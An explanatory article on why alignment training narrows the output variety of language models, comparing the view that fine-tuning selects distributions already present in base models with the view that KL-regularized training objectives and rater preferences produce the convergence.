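# Why alignment training converges on particular behaviours, and how far the pretrained model decides them

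## How a pretrained model becomes an assistant, and what it loses in variety

Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are large language models, which are neural networks that compute how probable each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is after any given text. Developers first train the network only to predict the next token, using trillions of tokens of web pages, books, papers and code. This stage is called pretraining, and a network that has had no other training is a base model. To generate text, software draws a token at random according to the computed probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the step. A base model therefore has a distribution of possible replies to any opening, some more likely than others.

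Further training, known as alignment training or post-training, turns the base model into an assistant that answers questions and follows instructions. The assistant is much more useful than the base model, but its answers are much less varied. When asked many times for a joke, a short poem or a random number, it keeps giving the same few answers, although many others would do. Researchers call this convergence, or mode collapse, the mode being the most probable value of a distribution. They disagree about why training settles on those particular answers, and the disagreement is mainly about what the base model already contained.

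### What a prompt does to a base model

For a base model, the prompt (the text a user supplies) works as evidence about what kind of document is under way, and the probabilities of everything that follows depend on it. The opening of a legal contract makes different continuations likely than the opening of a forum quarrel does. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (Samanta, Holtzman and West, 2026) measured this effect by having base models produce a random digit after 100 different openings, from the playful ("drum roll... your lucky number is:") to the formal ("According to my calculations, the number is"), and collecting 2,000 usable answers for each. With the network's weights unchanged, one opening produced a distribution with a clear peak at 7, while another produced a strong preference for 1.

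The same dependence lets a prompt turn a base model into a crude assistant with no further training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, put some sample conversations before it (one early version used fourteen), and let the model continue the assistant's turn. The model still only predicts text, but the prompt has made a helpful reply the most probable continuation.

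### The stages of alignment training

Developers want the helpful reply without the fourteen conversations, and they want that reply to be better. They usually start with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They collect prompts with good answers, written by people or other models, and train the network to predict those answers token by token. The objective is the same as in pretraining, but the set of texts is much smaller and more uniform.

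Demonstrations are expensive, and judging which of two answers is better is often easier than writing a good one. Preference optimisation trains the model on pairs of answers in which one has been marked as better. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the common method, training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, using a fixed earlier version of the model, called the reference model, as the baseline.

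In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces its own training material. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), a study of the energy used in RL, divides the work between a generator, which samples answers from the current model, and a trainer, which updates the network to make answers with a higher reward more probable. The reward can come from a separate model trained on human preferences between pairs of answers, an approach called RL from human feedback (RLHF). It can also come from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) explains that the Mellum 2 developers used automatic checks because every prompt in their training set allowed one and a reward model would have added noise. RLHF usually also includes a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving too far from the reference model. RL can only reward answers that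 the model has sampled, whereas SFT can train the model on answers it would practically never have given.

Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, shows the proportions. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining, followed by 100 billion tokens of more selective "midtraining", and then SFT, DPO and RL with automatic checks. For the 32-billion-parameter model, base training took about 47 days and the later stages about nine, a good part of which went on trying out settings. (The developers afterwards ran the RL stage for another 21 days on a smaller set of machines.)

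The order of the training stages varies. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss open model that goes through SFT, then RL with automatic checks, then DPO. Base models also now see assistant-style text before these stages begin. The midtraining mix of Olmo 3 deliberately includes instructions with answers and worked-out chains of reasoning, to prepare the model for later training, and ordinary web text now contains plenty of chatbot output. A habit in a recent base model may therefore come from another model's alignment training.

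### One prompt, before and after

Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked open models for a random integer from 1 to *N*. He directly computed the probability that a model writes each integer and then stops, which gives the whole distribution without sampling error. He had usable results for 15 pairs of a base model and its tuned counterpart, and in all 15 the tuned model's distribution was further from uniform than the base model's.

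The standard way to measure how much further is with entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the probability of each possible answer and the sum is over all of them. Entropy is zero when one answer has all the probability and greatest when all answers are equally likely. Raising *e* to the power *H* (with natural logarithms) gives the number of equally likely options that would be just as unpredictable, which is easier to picture. For integers from 1 to 30, Ansari's figures convert as follows.

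| Model | Favourite of the base model | Favourite of the tuned model | Equivalent number of options, base | Equivalent number of options, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 5 (6%) | 17 (99.96%) | 28.5 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 17 (18%) | 15 (99%) | 16.8 | 1.05 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 19 (4.5%) | 17 (19%) | 29.1 | 13.4 |
| SmolLM2 1.7B | 17 (6%) | 17 (7%) | 28.3 | 24.4 |

Tuning reduces variety in all four rows, but by very different amounts. SmolLM2 barely changes, while Gemma almost always answers 17 after tuning. The most common answer also varies between models, and in three of the four rows it differs between the base and tuned versions. The comparison is unavoidably imperfect because base and chat models need different kinds of prompt. Ansari gave the base models two worked examples to continue and the tuned models a chat message, with the answer position fixed in both.

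Entropy works as a measure of variety when the answers are numbers, because the options are few and easy to list. Poems and summaries hardly ever repeat word for word, so their wording can have high entropy even when the content is always the same. For such tasks researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a separate network computes from each text. Texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, sampled 16 answers to each prompt, averaged the similarity between their embeddings and subtracted the result from one. A score near zero means that all 16 answers have nearly the same meaning.

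When answers can be marked right or wrong, a common measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. At *k* = 1, it reflects what the model usually does. At *k* = 100 or more, it starts to show what the model can do at all, and a varied model that is often wrong may overtake a consistent one that repeats the same mistake.

Users often want this narrowing. If a statement is probably true, a model should say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times and "no" the fifth. The narrowing does harm in tasks that call for unpredictability or originality. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, had versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 play rock paper scissors against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities and countered its likeliest move. The 70-billion-parameter base model lost 15 more games in every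 hundred than it won, while Meta's own chat version lost 50 more than it won. In a small poetry contest, human judges found the base model's poems more original and the tuned models' poems more pleasant. The essayist Gwern points out in *Generative AI mode collapse* that the better quality of each answer is obvious immediately, but the sameness shows only across many answers.

### How the puzzle arose

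In 2022 Janus, a pseudonymous researcher, compared two models that OpenAI then sold access to. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42. The newer text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, usually settled on 97, and sometimes on 33 or 42. It also often gave the same answer when asked whether bugs are real, replying that there was no one answer. When Janus rewrote the middle of that reply, the text still tended to end with the same sentence.

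Raising the temperature, a setting that flattens the probabilities before a token is drawn, did not restore variety. At 1.4 the bugs answer hardly changed, and at 1.9 the text became nonsense before it became varied. This was evidence against the simplest explanation, that tuning had only scaled up preferences the base model already had. The ranking of the numbers was further evidence against it, since it looked mostly unrelated to the base model's ranking. One odd prompt, a transcript of a Python session calling a random-number function, did restore a nearly even spread.

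Janus attributed the effect to RLHF, and for some months nearly everyone who discussed it did the same. In late 2022 OpenAI published how it had trained its models, which showed that text-davinci-002 had been trained without RL. OpenAI had used supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that human raters had given the top score of seven. The later text-davinci-003 was trained with RLHF. When other researchers tried the random-number prompt on text-davinci-003 in 2023, the fixation on 97 was gone, and they found no consistent ranking of base, fine-tuned and RL models by entropy. Their evidence was thin, because they tested only a few prompts and nobody outside OpenAI could inspect the models' training data. Users also objected that text-davinci-003 was harder to steer than text-davinci-002 in other ways, above all because it made every poem rhyme.

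The correction undercut the obvious explanation, that convergence comes from something peculiar to RL. If imitating highly rated answers is enough to produce convergence, RL cannot fully explain it. But the top-rated outputs came mostly from earlier tuned models, some of which may have had RL, so fine-tuning could have copied a collapse that began in those models. Models with published checkpoints have since provided much firmer evidence that convergence can appear after fine-tuning alone. In Tulu 3 and OLMo 2, Samanta and colleagues found that the 100 openings that had led the base model to give such different digits produced nearly identical distributions after SFT, before any preference optimisation or RL.

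RL may also reduce variety. Kirk and colleagues compared SFT and RLHF versions of one model on summaries of Reddit posts, and found that the RLHF version's summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and meaning. They found no meaningful difference on longer, open-ended instructions, but suspected this was because their measures are suited to short texts.

### Impossible, improbable, or hard to prompt

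Arguments about what a base model "already contains" tend to run together three conditions that an answer can be in.

A language model can in principle produce almost any string, because the last step of its computation gives every token a probability above zero. When an output is impossible, the cause is usually the sampling software, which often discards the least likely tokens. Ansari reports that a small Qwen3 model could return any of the 30 integers when sampled from its full distribution. When the sampler kept only the most likely tokens, up to 95 per cent of the probability, the same weights could return only 5 integers on one computer and 11 on another. Researchers call the set of outputs a model can produce its support, but they nearly always mean outputs above some small probability threshold, and the choice of threshold can decide whether a later answer counts as new.

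An improbable answer is one the model can give but hardly ever does. The tuned Gemma model gives the 29 numbers other than 17 a combined probability of 0.04 per cent, so one of them would appear about once in 2,500 draws. A study that takes 100 samples would probably record those numbers as absent.

Whether a behaviour is hard to prompt is a separate question, because its probability always depends on the prompt. An answer can be very rare after a plain question and common after an unusual opening. For example, text-davinci-002 rarely chose numbers evenly until Janus framed the request as a Python session. So "the base model does not do this" usually means that it did not do it with the prompts someone tried. Ansari, who tried only one prompt on the base models, concludes that their outputs do not indicate which number their tuned versions will favour. Samanta and colleagues used 100 openings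 for each task and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

When an assistant keeps returning the same answer, some prompt might already have been able to draw that pattern from the base model, or later training might have created it. On the selection view, which Samanta and colleagues hold, SFT settles on one distribution that was already available in the base model, their "seed distribution", and the later stages mostly sharpen it. On the objective view, answers converge because of what the training rewards. An objective that scores each answer separately gives the model no reason to vary a good one. On the third view, alignment training adds preferences that no reasonable prompt would have drawn from the base model.

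## The view that alignment training selects a distribution the base model already has

The selection view began with an experiment by West and Potts, who asked Llama 3.1 models for a random integer from 0 to 10 and collected 1,500 valid answers from each. All the tuned versions strongly favoured 7, and the base models also favoured it, but by a much smaller margin. West and Potts suggested that the bias might start in pretraining and grow during alignment training. But they used only one wording of the request, and a base model's answers depend heavily on wording.

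Samanta, West and colleagues therefore tried each request with 100 different openings to the answer. They make the stronger claim that the whole distribution a model gives after SFT, including its second and third choices, closely matches one that the base model already gave after some opening. If this is right, alignment training selects which patterns the assistant shows from those that pretraining made available.

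### Crystallization as a model of training

Samanta and colleagues compare training with the freezing of a liquid that has been cooled below its freezing point. A liquid can stay liquid well below that point if it contains nothing on which a crystal can start to grow. When someone drops in a seed crystal, molecules attach to it in the arrangement it already has, and the order spreads. Samanta and colleagues divide training into three phases.

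In this analogy with crystallisation, the base model corresponds to the liquid. Each opening leads to its own distribution, much as each molecule in a liquid has its own velocity, and entropy corresponds to temperature. SFT corresponds to nucleation, the start of crystal growth, as the distributions after all 100 openings converge on one, the seed distribution. DPO and RL correspond to a settling phase similar to tempering, in which reheating relieves the stresses in a finished material without changing its general form. In this phase, probability moves towards the highest peaks of the seed distribution and mostly stays on answers that were already likely. This account predicts that later stages of training cannot move far from the pattern SFT has left.

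They present the result as an extension of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that alignment training mainly teaches a base model which of its existing styles and formats to use. Their larger aim is to persuade researchers to use theories from physics to predict how training will go, whereas most studies only record the outcome.

### The experiment and its measures

Each of the 15 tasks asked for a random choice from a fixed list. Some used ranges of integers, such as 0 to 100 or 1 to 500. Others asked for an odd or even number, a multiple of 5 or 10, a power of 2, a prime, a single digit or the roll of a die. Each prompt combined an instruction, which included a warning not to use Python code, with one of the 100 openings, which ranged from "Num:" to "Huzzah! The mystical orb reveals". The researchers collected 2,000 valid answers for each combination, skipping any opening after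 which fewer than 1% of replies were valid.

They did this for two model families, at four checkpoints (saved versions of a network) in each: the base model, the model after SFT, the model after DPO and the final model after RL. The Tulu 3 family starts from Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model. The OLMo 2 family starts from a 7-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI pretrained itself.

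Every task thus gives a cloud of up to 100 distributions per checkpoint, and the measures describe how the clouds lie relative to one another. For two distributions *x* and *y* over the same *n* answers, the distance is the mean squared error:

MSE(*x*, *y*) = (1/*n*) Σ (*xᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Let *B* be the set of the base model's distributions for a task and *S* the set of the SFT model's. The seed distribution is the member of *B* with the smallest average distance from the members of *S*:

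seed = the *b* in *B* that minimises (1/|*S*|) Σ MSE(*b*, *s*), summed over all *s* in *S*

The distance ratio then compares the SFT distribution furthest from the seed with the base distribution furthest from the seed:

distance ratio = max MSE(seed, *s*) ÷ max MSE(seed, *b*), over all *s* in *S* and all *b* in *B*

A low ratio means that even the SFT model's least typical opening produces something close to the seed, while some of the base model's openings produce something very different.

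The other measure, ProbMass, is for the settling phase, when a distribution may sharpen so much that its distance from the seed grows. To compute it, rank the seed's answers from the most probable down and keep them until their probabilities reach at least 0.9. Call the answers kept *K*. Then

ProbMass(*x*) = Σ *xᵢ*, summed over the answers in *K*

A small invented example with four possible answers shows how these work.

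| Distribution | A | B | C | D | MSE from seed | ProbMass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, opening 1 (the seed) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Base model, opening 2 | 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| SFT model, opening 1 | 0.03 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 0.03 | 0.0004 | 0.94 |
| SFT model, opening 2 | 0.07 | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 0.0004 | 0.86 |

The first base distribution is the seed because it is closer to the two SFT distributions, where distance is the average squared difference across answers. Both SFT distributions differ from it by 0.02 on every answer, so their average distance from it is 0.02² = 0.0004. The other base distribution differs from the first by 0.60, 0.20, 0.60 and 0.20, and the squares of these differences average 0.20. Its average distance from the SFT distributions is also about 0.20, because they are close to the first base distribution. The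 distance ratio is 0.0004 ÷ 0.20 = 0.002.

For ProbMass, C and B together reach 0.90, so those two answers form *K*. The base model's average is 0.50 and the SFT model's is 0.90, which is 1.8 times as high. A model that copies the seed exactly scores at least 0.9, and the maximum score is 1. If the SFT model matches the seed, DPO and RL can therefore raise its score by at most about 11 per cent, so most of any large rise in ProbMass must have come from SFT.

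### What happened to the two families

Averaged over the 15 tasks, the distance ratio fell sharply at SFT in both families. During DPO and RL, the distance from the seed grew slightly while ProbMass kept rising. With the base model's average set to 1.00, the final OLMo 2 model reached about 1.43 and the final Tulu 3 model about 1.28.

Because ProbMass cannot exceed 1, it can rise to 1.43 times the base model's average only if that average was 0.70 or lower, and to 1.28 times only if it was 0.78 or lower. The rise is real, but the set of answers that count is fairly broad. If the final models came close to 1, the average opening in the base models already put about 70 or 78 per cent of its probability on those answers.

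The task with integers from 1 to 500 did not fit the pattern. Its distance ratio fell at SFT and stayed low, but its ProbMass dropped too. Samanta and colleagues attribute this to the size of the list and suggest measures that account for the similarity between answers, since squared error treats 238 as no closer to 237 than 12 is. A more basic weakness is that squared error mostly reflects tall peaks, so on long lists a low ratio may show only that both distributions are flat. Suppose the seed spreads its probability evenly over 50 of the 500 numbers and the SFT model spreads its own evenly over 50 others. If a single base opening always leads to one number outside the seed's 50, the distance ratio is about 0.04. That would count as strong evidence of nucleation although the two distributions have no number in common. Sampling error adds to the problem, because 2,000 draws from an even distribution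 over 500 numbers would miss about nine of them.

They also tried two open-ended tasks, naming a random colour and giving a one-word metaphor for time, but the 100 openings did not yield a usable seed. They used the average SFT distribution instead and found that ProbMass rose through DPO and RL, as in the other tasks. This supports the settling phase but does not test the step from the base model to the SFT model, which is the step the selection view is about. Any training that made likely answers likelier would give the same result. They interpret the missing seed as a sign that 100 openings were too few for so large a space of answers, but it may also mean that the base model had no such distribution. These two tasks are also the ones most like the requests people make of assistants.

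### Choosing the seed after the fact

The definition of the seed uses the SFT model's outputs, so every task has a seed whatever SFT does. Suppose SFT in the example above had produced (0.60, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20) after both openings. The second base distribution would then have been the seed, with a distance ratio of 0.0025 ÷ 0.20, or about 0.01. SFT would have moved the model to nearly the opposite preferences, but the conclusion would still have been that SFT had selected a distribution already in the base model.

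The ratios could still have been high. If SFT had produced (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85), neither base distribution would have been close and the ratio would have been 0.9. The low ratios therefore show that the SFT distributions landed near a distribution that some opening could elicit from the base model. How surprising that is depends on how densely 100 varied distributions cover the space. A die has six outcomes and a digit ten, so some of the 100 candidates may lie fairly near almost any plausible target. Samanta and colleagues do not estimate how close a match chance alone would produce.

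The rule for admitting an opening is also loose. If the base model produced a valid number only once in 50 tries after an opening, that opening would still supply a distribution that could become the seed. Ansari was stricter and left out any model that gave a valid integer less than 10 per cent of the time, reasoning that the remaining distribution describes only a small minority of the model's output. This excluded the base version of Mistral 7B, which gave a bare integer only 2.7 per cent of the time. If he had kept it, its distribution would have ranked as the most even of all the models he measured.

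Ansari's figures are the nearest thing to an independent check, because he measured the same two base models with a prompt he had chosen in advance. For numbers between 1 and 30, OLMo 2's favourite moved from 19 to 17 after tuning (see the earlier table), and Llama 3.1's moved from 25 to 14, although the tuned Llama was Meta's own version and not Tulu 3. A different opening might still have brought out 17 or 14 in the base models. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, found with metaphors that different prompts bring out different favourites in the same base model, and that the favourite can change after tuning. The selection view can therefore accommodate Ansari's result, but it becomes a weaker claim if a base model has many favourites and the tuned model's favourite only has to be one of them.

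How models treat particular classes of number is more informative than which numbers they favour. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, the base models in Ansari's sample gave the two endpoints less than half as often as a typical number in between, and the tuned models almost never gave them. This is what we would expect if tuning sharpens an existing habit. But the typical base model barely avoided round numbers, giving multiples of 10 (excluding 100) 92 per cent of their fair share, while the typical tuned model gave none. If the selection view is right, some opening should make the base model avoid round numbers before any tuning. The 100 openings of Samanta and colleagues already include a task with integers from 0 to 100, so their data could show directly whether one does.

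### Two families with one recipe

Samanta and colleagues also tested whether seeds transfer between the families. For a given task, they searched one family's base distributions for the one closest to the other family's average SFT distribution. They then tracked this "foreign seed" through the other family's training and found that probability concentrated on it at SFT and afterwards, much as it had on that family's own seed. They conclude that seeds are properties of the task and of language data in general, and they describe the second family's training as a completely independent pipeline.

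OLMo 2's post-training was based on Tulu 3's, so the two are not independent. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the developers' own report, describes the post-training as the Tulu 3 recipe with adjusted settings and more attention to permissive licences. The set of 939,104 prompts used for SFT has a name beginning "tulu-3-sft", and DPO and RL also follow the Tulu 3 recipe. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for identifying which texts a model saw in training, takes its list of the subsets in OLMo 2's SFT data from the Tulu 3 paper. Two base models that learn from largely the same answers will probably give similar distributions afterwards, whatever they were like before. A base distribution close to one family's SFT average will then tend to be close to the other's.

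The search for the foreign seed has the same flaw as the search for the home one. The researchers say they identified it purely from the unaligned base model, with no knowledge of how the other family was trained, but they picked it by its closeness to the other family's SFT outputs. The test therefore shows that two separately pretrained models, given 100 openings each, can both produce outputs near the same target. This fits the idea that web text gives all base models similar number habits, but it does not show that either base model determined the target.

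West and Potts had already separated the effect of the recipe from that of the base model by testing Llama 3.1 with both the Tulu 3 training and Meta's own. With both recipes, the model's favourite number between 0 and 10 was 7. Larger ranges give less agreement. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) compared five model families on numbers from 1 to 100 and found that their favourites were 73, 47, 53, 42 and 1. If the seed depended only on the task, we would expect more agreement, although if the seed had several peaks, different families could settle on different ones.

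The OLMo 2 base model, like its successor Olmo 3, was trained on instructions with answers before SFT. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, about a sixth of the model's last 50 billion training tokens came from FLAN, a collection of such tasks. This hardly affects whether the pattern was there before SFT, but it weakens the claim that the pattern comes from ordinary text.

### A fixed list cannot reveal a new answer

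Samanta and colleagues describe the later stages as moving probability around within the support that SFT created, without adding to it. They could hardly have found anything else on these tasks, because their software discarded every reply that was not on the list of valid answers. A die roll, for example, could only be a number from one to six. Training could change the probability of each answer, but it could not produce a new kind of answer, as it might if the task were to write an argument or a line of poetry.

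Their definition of support also allows large changes. In the four-answer example, a final model that chose B 99 per cent of the time and C one per cent would have a perfect ProbMass of 1, although the seed preferred C by more than two to one. If the digit distribution were even, *K* would contain nine of the ten digits, and a model that always chose the same one of those nine would also score 1. ProbMass shows that the final model mostly avoids answers the seed made unlikely, but it does not explain why the model favours one likely answer over another.

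The researchers also sampled only from the most likely tokens that together made up 95 per cent of the probability. An answer that seems to appear during training may therefore only have become likely enough to pass that cutoff.

Work on deliberately changing these distributions suggests that fine-tuning can change them more freely than the crystal picture implies. In *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*, Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) trained 12 already tuned models, with between 0.6 and 27 billion parameters, to draw random numbers from distributions named in the prompt, such as a bell curve with a given centre and width. One method was ordinary SFT on answers sampled from the right distribution. On 12 kinds of distribution left out of the training, the typical error fell by a factor of two to four, even though one of these kinds had four separate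 peaks and no kind used in training had more than one within its range.

The training also made the models' choices more varied when they had to name a random city or animal. The number of first tokens needed to cover 90 per cent of the probability rose by a factor of ten to a hundred. The experiment does not refute the selection view, because Baldelli and colleagues explicitly asked for particular distributions, whereas Tulu 3's developers presumably gave little thought to how their model picks a digit. A base model may supply the distribution by default when the training data don't specify one. But since fine-tuning can override that default so easily, the default does not firmly limit later training.

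### Tests that could fail

The control that takes the least compute needs no new training. It shuffles the probabilities in the SFT model's average distribution for a task among the answers, so that, say, the share for 7 goes to 2, and then searches the same 100 base distributions for the nearest match. This is repeated many times. If the shuffled targets find matches nearly as close as the real one did, the closeness came from having many candidates. If the real match is much closer than almost all the shuffled ones, SFT has probably produced a distribution close to those that the base model in particular tends to produce.

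Even a good result there would leave the choice of seed unexplained. Explaining it requires predicting the seed before looking at the SFT model. One could use half of the tasks to find which openings best match the SFT outputs, choose one, and test how well it predicts the other half. One could also predict beforehand that the openings most like an assistant's reply, such as "Certainly, the number is", will match best. Either prediction would have to beat simple baselines, such as the average of all 100 base distributions. Samanta and colleagues list predicting the seed before SFT as an open problem.

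Separating the base model's influence from that of the data would require training one base model on several versions of an SFT set that differ only in a few hundred random-choice examples. The answers to those examples would follow a different distribution in each version, sometimes matching one of the base model's 100 distributions and sometimes far from all of them. The selection view predicts that the model will learn the matching distributions easily, and will fail to learn the distant ones or need many more examples. If it learned every distribution at the same speed, the base model's stock of distributions would matter much less than the crystallization account suggests.

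An earlier experiment comes closer to an intervention than the search for seeds does, although it concerns ordinary text. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured variety as the average number of effective choices for the next token, calculated from entropy in the same way as in the table of random numbers above. They let the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model write answers, but wherever its most likely next word had a low probability, they took one word from the 8-billion-parameter tuned model instead. Most of these borrowed words came early in the answer, and after them the base model's own choices became much narrower.

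This is good evidence that a few assistant-like words can make a base model's output less varied without any change to its weights. It is weaker evidence that the base model already had the tuned model's particular answers. The borrowed words came from a tuned model and replaced the base model's choices where it was least certain, so alignment training still influenced the output. Yang and colleagues also measured how much less varied the text became, and less varied text can still differ from what the tuned version of the same model would have written.

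### How much the physics explains

In physics, nucleation is a theory with numbers in it. The energy of a small crystal of radius *r* in a cooled liquid is roughly

Δ*G* = −(4/3)π*r*³*g* + 4π*r*²*γ*

where *g* is the energy released per unit of volume that solidifies and *γ* is the cost per unit of new surface. Below the critical radius 2*γ*/*g* a crystal tends to dissolve, and above it the crystal grows. From this physicists can estimate how long a liquid will wait before it freezes, and how the wait changes with temperature. The account of training has no counterpart yet for *g*, *γ* or the critical radius, so nobody can use it to calculate which distribution will win or how much SFT that will take.

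The mechanism also differs from that of a seed crystal, which causes the order around it because molecules that touch its surface take on its arrangement. The experiment gives no evidence that the distribution after one opening affects the distributions after the other 99. SFT changes weights that all the openings share, so their distributions move together. The base distribution nearest to where they end up may have had no effect on that outcome.

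The analogy does suggest questions that researchers might not otherwise have asked. Liquids freeze abruptly, and Samanta and colleagues describe the change at SFT as abrupt too, but they measured the model only before and after SFT. Checkpoints saved every few hundred steps during SFT would show whether the openings converge suddenly or gradually. Samanta and colleagues also ask whether some mixtures of training data could preserve the base model's variety through SFT, much as additives stop crystals from forming in a liquid.

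The comparison with a seed crystal would be strongest if researchers could change the outcome by changing the pretraining data. They could give otherwise identical copies of a model extra pretraining text in which people pick digits according to an unusual distribution, different for each copy, and then put all the copies through the same SFT. If each copy settled on the distribution in its own extra text, that text would have caused the outcome, as a seed does in a crystal.

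## The view that the training objective produces the convergence

The tuned Gemma 3 4B picks 17 more than 99.9 per cent of the time, which would need explaining even if the base model could already give every answer that the tuned model gives. On the objective view, the tuned model keeps picking 17 because training does not reward it for varying a good answer. For RL with a KL penalty, researchers can make this argument exact, because a short formula gives the distribution that maximises the objective.

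### The target of RL with a KL penalty

For a given prompt, let *q*(*y*) be the probability that the reference model gives answer *y*, *p*(*y*) the probability under the model in training, and *R*(*y*) the reward. RL with a KL penalty maximises

*J* = Σ *p*(*y*) *R*(*y*) − *β* Σ *p*(*y*) log(*p*(*y*)/*q*(*y*))

where both sums are over all possible answers. The first sum is the average reward, the second is the KL divergence from the reference model, and *β* is the price of that divergence. Now define a target distribution

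*t*(*y*) = *q*(*y*) exp(*R*(*y*)/*β*) / *Z*

where *Z* is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, gives a short proof that this target is the optimum. Taking logarithms of the definition and solving for the reward gives *R*(*y*) = *β* log *t*(*y*) − *β* log *q*(*y*) + *β* log *Z*. When this goes into *J*, the terms in *q* cancel and leave

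*J* = *β* log *Z* − *β* KL(*p* ‖ *t*)

*Z* does not depend on *p*, and a KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. *J* is therefore highest when *p* equals *t*. RL with a KL penalty moves the model towards a fixed distribution determined by the reward, the reference model and *β*. DPO comes from the same formula, rearranged so that training can use pairs of answers directly.

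Nobody can compute *Z* for a language model, because it sums over every possible text, but it cancels when we compare two answers:

*t*(A)/*t*(B) = *q*(A)/*q*(B) × exp((*R*(A) − *R*(B))/*β*)

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues from this ratio that low variety is often the correct solution to the problem developers set, and that more computing power or better optimisation would not prevent it.

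### Equal and unequal rewards

Suppose a prompt has two good answers, A and B. The reference model gives A a probability of 0.60, B 0.06, and wrong answers the remaining 0.34. If A and B earn the same reward, the exponential factor is one, and A stays ten times as likely as B whatever *β* is. Lowering *β* lets the model move further from the reference, but only by making wrong answers less likely. As *β* approaches zero, the target approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the reference model with its wrong answers removed. In this example, the filtered model would give A about 91 per cent and B about 9 per cent.

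Even a slight difference in reward can have an enormous effect. At *β* = 0.01, an advantage of 0.1 in reward multiplies the odds by *e*¹⁰, about 22,000. At *β* = 0.001, which GX-Chen and colleagues describe as a common setting, the factor is *e*¹⁰⁰, a number with 44 digits. The reward can also overturn the reference model's ranking. If the reference model makes A ten times as likely as B, but B earns 0.1 more, then at *β* = 0.01 the target makes B about 2,200 times as likely as A. The two are equally likely when *β* equals the reward gap divided by the natural logarithm of their original ratio, which here is 0.1/ln 10, or about 0.043. GX-Chen and colleagues checked this rule in a simulation with 100 possible outputs. It predicted that the preferred peak would change at a *β* of about 0.13, and the change occurred between 0.15 and 0.10.

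Small gaps in reward matter most when the scores come from a model trained on human preferences, because such a model rarely gives two equally good jokes exactly the same score. The gap may just be an error in the reward model, but at a low *β* it can lead the assistant to tell the same joke every time.

When rewards are equal, the title of the paper by GX-Chen and colleagues is stronger than their result. They count a distribution as diverse only if all the high-reward answers have high probability, so a model that starts out ten times as likely to give one of these answers as another, and stays that way, doesn't count as diverse. But that imbalance was there before RL, which only failed to correct it.

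*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach what looks like the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. Its proof correctly shows that every answer the reference model could give keeps a probability above zero, but an answer with a probability of one in 10⁴³ will never appear in practice.

Other researchers attribute the convergence to the direction of the KL divergence used as a penalty in training. The usual penalty is the "reverse" KL divergence, KL(*p* ‖ *q*). A simple model that minimises its reverse KL divergence from a distribution with several peaks tends to settle on one peak, while one that minimises the forward version, KL(*q* ‖ *p*), tends to cover them all. *Beyond Mode Collapse* and *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) both trace the loss of variety to reverse KL and propose alternatives. GX-Chen and colleagues object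 that a forward KL penalty only gives training a different target, *βq*(*y*)/(*Λ* − *R*(*y*)), where the constant *Λ* makes the probabilities add up to one. Under this formula too, equally rewarded answers keep the ratio they had under *q*.

### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that human raters tilt the reward towards common answers. Psychologists have found that people tend to like text more, and believe it more readily, when it is familiar and easy to process. Raters with this habit, which Zhang and colleagues call typicality bias, will often choose the more conventional of two equally good answers. The paper represents the resulting reward as

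*R*(*y*) = *U*(*y*) + *α* log *q*(*y*)

where *U* is the answer's real usefulness, *α* is the strength of the bias, and the base model's log-probability stands in for familiarity. (A further term, the same for every answer to a prompt, has no effect on the result.) Since exp(*α* log *q*/*β*) is the same as *q* raised to the power *α*/*β*, the target becomes

*t*(*y*) ∝ *q*(*y*)^(1 + *α*/*β*) × exp(*U*(*y*)/*β*)

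Any positive *α* makes the exponent greater than one. If A and B are equally useful, an exponent of 2 turns a ratio of ten to one into a hundred to one, and an exponent of 3 turns it into a thousand to one.

To estimate *α*, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated answers separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, they found that the answer to which a base model assigned the higher probability also tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of *α* was 0.57 with Llama 3.1 405B as the base model and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07. An increase of one standard deviation in the probability gap raised the odds of the better rating by 42 to 47 per cent. Estimates from all 28,283 pairs, adjusted for correctness, were lower, at 0.46 and 0.49.

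This is good evidence that raters favour text to which base models assign high probability, but weaker evidence that they are biased. Two equally correct answers can differ in clarity or completeness, and a badly written answer is probably also improbable. The sharpening would occur either way, because it only requires reward to rise with probability.

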